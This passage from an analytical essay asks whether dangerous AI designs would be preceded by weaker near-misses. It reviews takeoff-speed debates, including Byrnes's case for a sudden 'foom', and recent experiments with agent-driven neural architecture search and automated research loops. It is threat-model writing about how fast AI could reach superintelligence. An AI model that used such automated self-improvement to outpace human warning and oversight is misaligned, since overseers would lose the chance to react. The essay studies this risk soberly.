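Both kinds of design may need the same missing part. Suppose that neither can appear until somebody adds this part to the library, and that the chances per trial then jump to 10^−5 for a near-miss and 10^−6 for a dangerous design. A near-miss would still come first 91 percent of the time. But the search might run for years without producing either kind, and then, at a billion trials a month, produce the first dangerous design an average of 44 minutes after the part is added.

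Near-misses may also come in families of closely related designs. If they are still ten times as common as dangerous designs, but always appear in families of a hundred while dangerous designs appear singly, a new family of near-misses is ten times rarer than a dangerous design. The average number of near-misses before the first dangerous design is still ten, but the chance of seeing any falls to 9 percent, and when any do appear, there are at least a hundred. If dangerous designs also come in families of a hundred, the chance returns to 91 percent.

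The laboratory might also read its results in batches, as it would if a search ran unattended. With batches of a billion independent trials, there is an 86 percent chance that it will see a batch with near-misses and no dangerous design before it sees one with a dangerous design. The chance falls to 37 percent with batches of 10 billion, and to about one in 22,000 with batches of 100 billion, because the first batch is then likely to contain about a hundred near-misses and ten dangerous designs. This is Ofer's case of near-misses inside a single run. The order in which people learn about designs therefore matters more than the order in which a computer produces them.

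Once a guided search finds a near-miss, it tries similar designs, which are more likely to include a dangerous one. This makes it very likely that a weaker design will come before the dangerous one, but it also shortens the time between them, perhaps to a few hours.

### Gradual or sudden arrival

The dispute about architecture search is part of an older one about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually. Paul Christiano, another of the optimists in Shah's newsletter, argued that it will in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which predicts that the world economy will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He reasoned that before anyone has a system that does a valuable job extremely well, somebody will usually have one that does it a little worse, and people will already be making money from it.

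Christiano gave two reasons for this in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. It generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and the bigger the potential reward, the more people are already working on it. Small ideas with huge effects are therefore rare in large industries such as machine learning or semiconductors. The Wright brothers could get ahead because their first aircraft had almost no commercial value, so hardly anyone was competing with them.

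Yudkowsky answered that weaker predecessors often exist but give little warning. An almost critical nuclear pile did precede the first critical one in Chicago, but only by an hour. The Wright brothers did build prototypes before their famous aircraft, but these were not machines that flew 80 percent slower. Yudkowsky also questioned the idea that several companies would each spend $10 billion, and benefit considerably, before anyone spent $100 billion. That idea assumes that returns grow smoothly with spending, with no large threshold. Shah's series of ever larger searches depends on the same assumption.

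Another participant objected to using the history of technology at all, arguing that nature doesn't limit how much effect a first version can have. A person in 1800 could not have worked out the power of an atomic bomb from the record of steam engines and telescopes. Shah, who joined the debate, replied that the record still gives a starting point. If about one technology in twenty has brought a sudden large change, then the estimated chance that AI will do so starts at about 5 percent, and it should rise only if there is a specific reason to think AI is different. The bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was such a reason. Shah saw nothing comparable for AI, because the human brain did not seem fundamentally different from an artificial neural network.

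K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect many weaker systems. Drexler argued that AI research is a collection of tasks, such as proposing, training and testing designs, and that developers can automate these tasks one at a time. Research then speeds up without any single system that rewrites itself. The result is a growing range of specialised services, including one that develops new services, and the general ability belongs to the whole collection. This process is closer to mass experiment than a lone self-improving machine is, and it would produce many limited systems along the way. But a narrow service can still be dangerous, and somebody could combine several harmless services into a dangerous system.

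The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from his theory that intelligence is a large set of tools, most of them not very general, which people will have to find one by one. If so, no single discovery would make much difference. Hanson inferred that human-level AI was probably centuries away, which now looks far too long.

Shah agreed with much of this but suspected that a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, explain how humans pick up so many skills. Almost every task requires these abilities at close to human level. AI could therefore improve at them steadily for years and then quickly overtake people on a great many tasks. There would be near-misses, but a benchmark that counted the tasks on which AI beats people would barely show them.

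### An algorithm with no impressive predecessors

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for a sudden arrival. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning here AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes, who had earlier expected people to write the crucial learning algorithm themselves, argues that once they have a version that does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. This would take at most two years, and a single training run could pass both points within a week. The scenario *AI 2027*, which follows the development of language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

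Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and Byrnes thinks it runs one general learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers using this one design, without modification. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

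Such an algorithm might have few useful near-misses. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but an algorithm like the brain's would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it. Any early version of the new algorithm would also have to compete with language models for money and attention, and most people would see it as an obscure research topic until it could do things that language models can't. On this account near-misses do come first, but only a few specialists hear of them, and even they may not recognise them as near-misses.

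Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Since GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 2 × 10^22. The $4.1 billion cluster described earlier could then run about 5,000 full-size trials in thirty days instead of one. The price of a full-size trial, the greatest practical obstacle to mass experiment, would largely disappear. A thousand research agents working at a human researcher's pace would also finish thirty person-years of work in eleven days, plus the time for training runs, which Byrnes expects to take a couple of weeks each. If all these guesses were right, mass experiment would be very fast and would give very little warning.

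But Byrnes doesn't defend the compute figure in the essay, and the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement. One commenter complained that the essay combines fairly uncontroversial points with controversial ones that rest on intuition.

Some valuable results stay undiscovered for a long time, which weakens the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions as examples. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, was also still unsolved when Byrnes wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines. But if AI systems can find what people have missed, they could well find the new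 learning algorithm too, and their progress would then be part of the warning.

### Objections to the sudden version

In the most detailed reply to Byrnes, a commenter thinks that weaker and less efficient versions of the new algorithm would come first. The first useful version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but somebody with a very large cluster could still run it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That version could already automate large parts of AI research. Developers would probably also combine it with language models, so its effects would partly blend into existing trends.

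The commenter also denied that an algorithm with a simple core must be quick to develop. About thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from the basic idea to current systems took many years of research. Byrnes answered that anyone who expects gradual progress has to identify an obstacle that would let the new algorithm do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes couldn't think of one. The commenter suggested inefficiency, since closing a thousandfold gap with the brain would take time. That seems reasonable, although it assumes that the gap exists and that developers won't close most of it while the algorithm is still obscure.

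Both sides used board games as evidence. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours, so the near-misses in that run lasted about a day. But the field as a whole took many years to progress through the range of human skill in both chess and Go, and programs that imitated people or followed human rules of thumb played fairly well along the way.

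The commenter estimated that a system like AlphaZero gains two to four standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the commenter expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held over the whole distance, it would take about 38,000 times as much compute. A search with a huge cluster to spare could use 30 times as much compute almost at once, but a 38,000-fold increase would probably take years of building hardware or improving algorithms.

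Another commenter argued that evolution works by local search, so the brain's algorithm must have developed through many changes that were each useful on their own. Partly intelligent versions of it should therefore exist. If the algorithm contains about twenty separate innovations, researchers might find a few, build something impressive and then need a long time to find the rest. This applies Shah's argument about fragility to the brain. It is good evidence that intermediate designs exist, but one innovation could still account for most of the benefit.

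Engineers also needn't follow evolution's order. A third commenter compared them to someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. People developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but the copy might do nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly argued that an unfinished version of the AI would lack something essential and so would impress no one. A search that recombines parts from a library might likewise produce nothing that works until it has every part, as in the earlier example of the five components.

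Imitation could make the arrival more gradual. The first commenter expected developers to train early versions of the new algorithm on large amounts of human text, which would make them useful sooner. Byrnes replied that people learn by predicting what others will say, which is different from copying it. When a friend says something puzzling, a sensible person asks what it means instead of repeating it. Byrnes therefore expects a system that relies on imitation to do no better than existing language models. The commenter answered that developers only have to find some way to use human data, whether or not the brain uses it that way. Developers have a strong commercial reason to try, and even a modest success would produce the visible intermediate systems that Byrnes thinks will be missing.

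People could also decide to take the last steps slowly. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing. He thinks going slowly would gain months at best.

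## Experiments in automated architecture design

The arguments so far depend on how the good designs are distributed in a search space, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. Researchers have been running architecture searches since 2016. These are tiny compared with the engineer's scheme, but they give some evidence about what a search finds, how large the gains are, and how well small tests predict results at large scale.

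### Early searches

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers one choice at a time. A computer trained each classifier and scored it on images kept out of the training. The controller then adjusted its parameters to make the choices in high-scoring designs more likely, and proposed new designs. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The best design misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 3.74 percent for the best human design of a similar type. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit Zoph and Le with first showing that such a controller could compete with human designers, although it needed a very large amount of compute.

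A year later Zoph, Le and two colleagues cut the GPU time needed from 22,400 days to 2,000. They searched for a small cell on CIFAR-10 instead of a whole network, then stacked many copies of the cell to classify the larger photographs in ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories. Their network, NASNet, classified 82.7 percent of the images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published human design. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues used evolution to search the same set of possible cells, repeatedly copying a good design, changing one part and discarding the oldest design. They trained about 20,000 designs and reached 83.9 percent on ImageNet after enlarging the best one.

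But people had drawn up the list of parts, taking it from networks that already worked. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed how much this helped. They picked designs at random from the search space that DARTS, a leading search method, had explored, and got an error of 2.85 percent on CIFAR-10, against 2.76 percent for DARTS. On a small language test, random choice did slightly better than DARTS. As Jeong and colleagues note, several other studies have found that the search space matters at least as much as the search method. Almost any search method looks effective in a good space, but somebody has to build a new space for each kind of problem.

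Real and colleagues tried to remove this limit in 2020 with AutoML-Zero. Its search space contained only basic mathematical operations, and evolution started from empty programs, yet the search arrived at two-layer neural networks trained with gradients. One of the engineer's critics had doubted that simple evolution could ever do this, but AutoML-Zero shows that it can, even with such basic operations. However, the tasks were very small, the search needed a prohibitive amount of compute relative to its results, and people had known the method it found for decades.

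### Agents that write new code

A language model can write parts that are not on a predefined list. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, used this ability in Genesys, a system that searches for a better version of the block that a language model repeats many times. A block can be almost any code that gives an output of the same shape as its input, does not use later words and can be trained with gradients. Genesys stores each block as a tree of smaller units. One agent consults a library of 297 research papers and proposes changing a unit or joining units from two earlier blocks. A second agent criticises the proposal, and others write and check the code.

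The agents produced 1,162 designs, and the system trained 1,062 of them. It tested new designs in models with as few as 14 million parameters, then retested fewer and fewer of them at larger sizes, up to 350 million. The best designs beat comparable models built like GPT-2 (a 2019 transformer) and Mamba2 (a 2024 alternative to the transformer) on six of nine common benchmarks. After about a thousand trials, the agents' best designs were therefore roughly level with good human designs, or slightly ahead. Much of the difficulty was in getting working code. Writing and checking one unit at a time raised the share of usable designs by about 86 percentage points, compared with asking a language model for the whole block.

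A month later another group made much bolder claims. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a search system named ASI-Arch in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They first called the paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title. The original title compares the work to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players using moves that experts had not expected.

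ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. A standard transformer compares each new word with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A network with linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each word. This takes much less compute on long texts, but the memory can lose details. Xu and colleagues started from DeltaNet, a human design from 2024 that corrects its memory whenever the memory gives a wrong prediction.

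ASI-Arch's language models read summaries of about 100 papers, proposed changes, wrote the code, repaired it when it failed and analysed the results. Each trial trained a model of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The system ran 1,773 trials in about 10,000 GPU hours, an average of less than six each. Of the designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours.

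At the largest size, DeltaNet averaged 51.04 percent on 14 benchmarks, Mamba2 51.38 and the best new design 52.01. The new design beat Mamba2 by 0.63 points and DeltaNet by 0.97, nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34-point lead over DeltaNet. The five finalists averaged 51.60, only 0.22 points above Mamba2, and one scored below Mamba2.

Differences this small could easily be noise. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet, predicted text better than the original but averaged 0.58 points lower on the benchmarks, partly because it scored five points lower on a reading test named QA4MRE. Scores on that test move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests it has 120 questions, so Gated DeltaNet answered six fewer correctly than DeltaNet.

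The finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. If they had instead given every model the same time on the chips, DeltaNet would have trained on considerably more text and the finalists' lead would probably have been smaller.

Another claim was that discoveries grow almost in proportion to the number of trials, so more compute reliably brings more of them. But this counts every design that meets a fixed threshold, and the count would also grow in proportion to trials if the system learned nothing and each trial had the same chance of success. The speed claim depends on how fast the best design improves. Average loss and benchmark scores among the top 50 designs did keep improving, which is better evidence, although the gains at full size were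 still small.

ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss, the average error in its predictions, is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because such a design probably has access to the words it is supposed to predict. The rule is sensible, since such leaks are surely much more common than breakthroughs, but it would also discard a real breakthrough with a loss that low. In a later run of 120 attempts, the best design's loss was 6.4 percent below DeltaNet's, not far from the cut-off.

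*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes another system that worked on linear attention. The system used a similar library of about 150 entries from 100 papers, and the paper gives the same comparison with Mamba2's gain, so it adds little independent support.

### Rearranging standard layers

Other searches keep the same parts and change their order. Most of a transformer consists of attention layers, which move information between words, alternating with MLP layers, which process each word separately. With two choices for each of 32 layers, there are more than four billion possible patterns. In *Composer*, Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026) searched such patterns with Bayesian optimisation instead of using language models as designers. This statistical method predicts from earlier scores which untested design is most worth trying.

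Composer tested very small networks with six or sixteen layers on artificial puzzles, then repeated or stretched the winning patterns to full depth. One winner was two attention layers followed by four MLPs. At a billion parameters, that pattern averaged 60.83 percent on six benchmarks, against 58.69 for the layout of Meta's Llama 3.2, which Acun and colleagues trained on the same data. It also trained faster, because it has fewer attention layers. But the best earlier human design, a rearrangement called the Sandwich Transformer published in 2020, had the same loss as the new pattern and averaged 59.88 percent, only about one point lower.

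Some of the same researchers at Meta then gave a similar task to agents. Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, describe AIRA-Compose, in which 11 agents had 24 hours to search arrangements of attention, MLP and Mamba layers. Three choices for each of sixteen layers would give 43 million patterns. The agents tested models with millions of parameters, and the researchers enlarged the most promising designs to 350 million, one billion and three billion. This gave 14 new architectures. At a billion parameters, the best pure transformer improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4 percent, and the best hybrid with Mamba layers by 3.8 percent. Both beat the designs Composer had found.

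These are useful gains for a day's work, but people had already defined the design space, the building blocks and the tests, as Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes. Developers were already mixing attention and Mamba layers, so the agents contributed better proportions and a better order.

Pepe and colleagues also tried a harder task, AIRA-Design, in which 20 agents had to write training scripts and new attention mechanisms for long sequences. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs, the agents' best designs came within 2.3 percent of the best human result for matching documents and within 2.6 percent for classifying text. The agents had beaten standard human designs when rearranging known layers, but fell slightly short of the best human work when they had to invent a mechanism.

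### Many trials on small problems

Small networks for specialised tasks allow hundreds of full trials on ordinary hardware. In Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS, a language model first proposes and tests up to 160 designs for a task. It then divides the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, for at most about 10^18 combinations. A conventional evolutionary search tests up to 160 of these combinations. Each trial runs on one older gaming GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory and takes at most an hour.

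AgentNAS beat all the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying heart signals to predicting fluid flow. On ten of the tasks, the language model's own design already beat the baselines before the evolutionary search began. The search usually helped, and in one test of image recognition on a sphere it reduced the error from 45.08 to 38.71 percent. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model improves its designs quickly and then stalls, while evolutionary search can go further by testing combinations systematically. This favours the engineer's idea of a library and a search over it, as long as a language model writes the library.

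Jeong and colleagues hid the subject of seven tasks from the language model, and AgentNAS won only three of them. Even an expert who knew the subject would have struggled to design a strong network for those three. The best of six conventional search methods did better on the other four. The baselines were the benchmarks' published designs, which may not be the best a determined specialist could build today.

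Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, tested how much language models add to a search for neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physics equations, for example by predicting how a fluid will move from its starting state. They simulated 16 laboratories, each with one agent that planned designs and another that reviewed other laboratories' work. Laboratories with many citations founded new ones, which replaced those that nobody cited. Each design was a sequence of two to eight blocks, and each block was one of five kinds, so there were about 490,000 possible sequences before the agents chose widths and other settings.

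Each run tested 320 designs over 20 rounds on a single gaming GPU, and Loo and Braga-Neto ran the community three times on each of five problems. They then repeated everything with simple numerical rules in place of the language models. The two versions were equally accurate on all five problems, within the variation between runs, but the version with language models took two to four times as long. On the problem of flow through a porous material, the discovered design tied with DeepONet, a human design. On the main fluid problem, its error was 0.0005, against 0.0002 for the best human design. Several hundred trials per run did not produce a design clearly more accurate than the human ones, though stronger agents might have done better, since the language model had only 12 billion parameters.

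Large improvements can also reflect a poor starting point. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), agents raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.91 to 94.11 percent. The first design was little better than guessing, which would score 10 percent, and the final accuracy was below the 96.35 percent that Zoph and Le had reached a decade earlier. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents were looking for lightweight networks. In separate searches on medical images, the agents reached the state of the art.

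### Sixteen researchers and 63 designs

The best evidence about current agents comes from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026). In this study, 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on the linear attention problem. Each had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose recent designs had done well, but still gave some to those with few trials.

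In each of the team's 80 attempts, an agent proposed a change, two reviewers examined it and another agent wrote the code. The search trained 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters. The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026 that is much harder to beat than the original DeltaNet. Liu and colleagues also set stricter conditions than Xu and colleagues had, giving every design the same amount of compute and limiting each training step to 1.2 times the duration of GDN2's.

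The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2. The original memory gives a different answer to each query, while the new one supplies the same background information to all of them. When the two together make a wrong prediction, the network corrects the new memory first, then uses the original to correct the remaining error. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat GDN2 in every category of test. It also beat two other human designs, though by less in some categories. On common-sense questions, for example, it led GDN2 by 1.88 points but the best human design by only 0.63.

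Liu and colleagues reran the search with parts of the team's organisation removed. They scored each design by its average improvement over GDN2 on three kinds of test, scaled by how much scores normally vary. The full team's best score was 1.04, compared with 0.54 without the different backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with equal turns for every agent. The search without different backgrounds stopped improving after attempt 22, while the full team found its best design on attempt 68. Luck may explain part of these differences, because a single good idea can decide a search this short. But the variants trained slightly more designs than the full team, so the number of trials can't explain its lead.

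Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so by a rough calculation a trial in ASI-Arch used around 10^17 FLOP and a trial in the CFDN search around 10^19. The newer CFDN search ran about one twenty-eighth as many trials but used roughly a hundred times as much compute on each, or about four times as much in total. The earlier calculations about noisy tests support this move towards fewer and better experiments, which is rather different from the engineer's picture of millions of candidates.

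### From small models to large ones

CFDN's gains at two sizes can be compared directly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
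| Perplexity on LAMBADA stories | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts hidden in a text | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, CFDN's advantage in perplexity shrank from 3.1 to 1.9 percent on Wikipedia text and from 4.4 to 1.6 percent on LAMBADA. Its advantage in finding hidden facts fell from four points to less than half a point, while its advantage on common-sense questions grew. CFDN was still the better design, but nobody could have predicted from the small test how large its advantage would be, or even what kind.

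The quick tests used during the search were even more misleading. In them, CFDN scored 21 points higher than GDN2 at finding hidden facts, but in the full evaluation of the same small models it scored only four points higher. The discrepancy may be due to chance or to the quick tests' different scoring method. Either way, the search chose CFDN partly on a score that overstated its quality.

Acun and colleagues studied how the choice of small test affects the search. When they shrank the model and its web text together, down to four million parameters and about 99 million tokens, the search found designs that barely beat Llama 3.2 at a billion parameters, and the lead shrank with further training. Keeping the models large worked better but took more than 25 days of GPU time. The artificial puzzles gave good designs in less than an eighth of that time, perhaps because tiny models can learn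 them. The proportions of the test networks also mattered. Testing shallow networks at full width made three attention layers followed by three MLPs look best, although the two-and-four pattern was better at full size.

With the puzzles, the small-scale ranking of designs mostly held at larger scale. Acun and colleagues took designs from across that ranking, from worst to best, and trained them at a billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. This seems to favor mass experiment, but part of the ranking was easy to get right, because the worst design had only MLP layers and the next had only attention layers. A search has to separate the best designs from good ones, and the top scorer in the small test did worse at full size than a design that combined the most common features of several high scorers.

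Comparing designs at several scales is more reliable than comparing them at one. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for this. Researchers train a new design and a baseline at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, fit a curve to each design's losses and see which curve is lower. They then train a billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens to check whether the gain lasts. They compare models only after each training stage has finished, because the ranking of two designs can reverse near the end.

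The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to their own baselines matched the measured losses to within about 0.25 percent on average. Composer improved loss by about 1 percent, and CFDN improved it by about 0.7 percent on Wikipedia text, so researchers could probably detect such gains with curves this accurate, within the range of the tests. A design only 0.2 percent better would be very hard to identify.

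In its simplest form, the full procedure takes about 10^21 FLOP per design. The $4.1 billion cluster described earlier could run it on about 90,000 designs in thirty days, so a rich company could afford a very thorough search at this scale. But the largest model in the procedure uses about 20,000 times less compute than GPT-4 did. Composer's largest training budget, 4 × 10^20 FLOP, was also far below GPT-4's. Although Composer has results at eight billion parameters, that budget is enough to train a model of that size on only about eight billion tokens. None of the agents' designs in these experiments has been tested near the scale of a leading model.

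Researchers could try to bridge the gap by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can do this. They collected records of past experiments and chose 30 problems on which a standard curve predicts poorly. For each problem, an agent had to find a formula to predict the results of larger experiments. Meng and colleagues scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

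When eight leading agent systems received all the small-scale results, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose which experiments to buy, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of runs that did no better than guessing the average, or gave no usable answer, rose from 11 to 32 percent. Agents that bought every result did about as well as before, so the drop came from the choice of experiments. The agents tended to buy cheap ones, which often left out the conditions that would have shown how the curve behaves at larger sizes. Good scores did not require spending more, since the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent only 4 percent of the cost of the full set.

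This is a serious weakness for mass experiment. The larger experiments in these problems typically use only about seven times the resources of the small ones, and an architecture search has to extrapolate much further. AIRA-Compose has the same problem. Pepe and colleagues found that one of its designs improves with scale 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2. If the trend continued, the design would have a huge advantage at the size of a leading model, but this is still a prediction because their largest models had three billion parameters.

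### New mechanisms or new combinations

Most of the winning designs recombine known parts. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the source of the ideas in each ASI-Arch design. About 52 percent came from the human papers in the library, 38 percent from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10 percent were original. Among the 105 best designs, 45 percent of the ideas came from experiments and only 6.6 percent were original. The best designs relied heavily on two standard tools: gates, which control how much information passes through, and convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. More exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, were more common among the weaker designs.

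Loo and Braga-Neto's agents combined parts even more readily, choosing to mix blocks from different families in 99.8 percent of their decisions, partly because their instructions told them to preserve variety. The simple rules often settled on a single family and were just as accurate. Mixing parts therefore produces designs that look new but are not necessarily better.

CFDN comes closer to a new mechanism, and the agents reached it in several steps. One agent added the second memory, building on an earlier human design. Another changed what that memory represents, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version corrected the original memory first, which improved text prediction but made the other results worse. A fourth agent inferred that the order was wrong and reversed it. A program that kept only high-scoring designs might well have discarded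 the failed version, and with it the evidence that the order was wrong. Byrnes expected this kind of reasoning from human researchers, and it helps explain how 63 designs could be enough.

Even so, CFDN improves one component of a known kind of network. Liu and colleagues let the agents change how the memory works, but fixed the network's depth and width and the training method. They compared the result with other linear attention designs, so their work doesn't show that agents have beaten the best models companies use. All these searches rewarded designs for doing better at familiar tasks. None rewarded continual learning or any other ability that a larger transformer might lack, so they were unlikely to find a design that was valuable for such an ability.

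The searches support one part of Shah's case for near-misses. Good designs had many relatives that were almost as good. About 78 percent of the top ASI-Arch designs from the second half of the search descended directly from designs in the first half, and CFDN had several working ancestors. The searches showed no sign of a fragile design that beat everything else.

Outsiders might still see few of these near-misses because, as Wang and colleagues complain, companies seldom publish the designs they try and abandon. The experiments also can't show whether dangerous abilities would appear as gradually as the scores improved, because models with 20 million or 150 million parameters are far too weak to have them, whatever their architecture.

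## Experiments with many research agents

None of the searches described so far used more than a few dozen agents. A mass experiment would use thousands, and the benefit would depend on how much their ideas differ. If a thousand agents all propose the same experiment, the laboratory learns no more than it would from one.

### One agent in a loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a 630-line program in which a language model experiments on a much smaller one. The agent edits the small model's training code, trains the model for about five minutes on one GPU and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and undoes it if not, then tries another.

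Kahn reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, the changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster, so on average each one added about half a percent and took 35 experiments to find. Random trials would probably have done worse. By the rule Jones proved, 700 independent draws set only about seven records, whereas autoresearch can build on its successes because it starts each trial from the best version so far.

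Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model that used the company's data, and reported a 19 percent improvement after 37 experiments. A model that nobody has tuned carefully often has easy gains left, so it is hard to tell from one night how long the improvement would have continued.

Some critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which includes architecture search. Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from previous experiments and consult the internet. This is a little unfair because the older searches did learn from their scores, although they could never leave their search space. The 20 changes were adjustments to one small model's training, and the agent was not improving itself.

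Karpathy wants the next version to imitate a whole research community instead of a single doctoral student. Many agents would tune small models in parallel, the most promising ideas would move up to larger and larger models, and people could contribute if they wished. This is very close to the scheme the engineer described in 2023, except that language models replace the library of parts. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use this approach and thinks the only obstacles are engineering problems.

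Some evidence suggests that working in parallel helps. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude Research, which used several agents and scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on an internal test, although it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Running searches side by side also cut the time for complicated questions by up to 90 percent. But these gains depend on dividing a task into parts that need little shared information. Unlike looking things up, a line of research in which each experiment depends on the last is hard to divide this way.

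### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Karpathy's experiments took minutes and had one obvious measure of success. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, tried the same loop at Amazon, where a trial could take most of a day. Over twelve weeks they ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of the company's book recommendations. One part places each book on a kind of map, near the books its buyers are likely to want next. The other sorts books into groups and subgroups of similar titles. A map trial took 9 to 19 hours and cost about 760 times as much as a grouping trial, which took 6 to 52 minutes.

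Chandran and colleagues scored the map by how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. An engineer had raised this to 3.79 percent in four weeks. An agent that could change only the settings and the architecture reached only 3.73 percent. An agent that could rewrite the whole training program reached 4.17 percent, and more trials did not improve it. Adding a second agent to correct the code before each trial raised the score to 5.48 percent. Then adding a critic, an agent that stepped in only when five trials had brought little improvement, raised the best score to 6.90 percent.

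The critic's most useful message was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The critic told the first agent to describe each book by the other books its buyers had chosen, and within three trials the score rose from 5.48 to 5.98. Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents work well within one approach but need an outside suggestion to try a different one.

For the map, however, the outsider was just another language model that read the same results. If a second model with different instructions can restart a stalled search, stalling is a much smaller obstacle than it first seems. But the critic was a stronger model than the agent it advised (Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.6), so its success may be due as much to ability as to its separate role. Chandran and colleagues also acknowledge that they added the agents one after another, so each new team had the benefit of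 all the earlier trials.

The 6.90 percent figure is partly luck, because it comes from the best of 11 test dates for the final model. The average was 6.18 percent, which is still 63 percent better than the engineer's version.

In the work on groups, a single agent nearly doubled the quality score, from 0.348 to 0.691. A person then changed the direction of the search several times, once for the worse, and the final score was 0.735. The agent made almost nine tenths of the total gain before anyone redirected it. Stalling matters little to a company that wants a better product this quarter, but it could ruin a search that needs a long series of new approaches.

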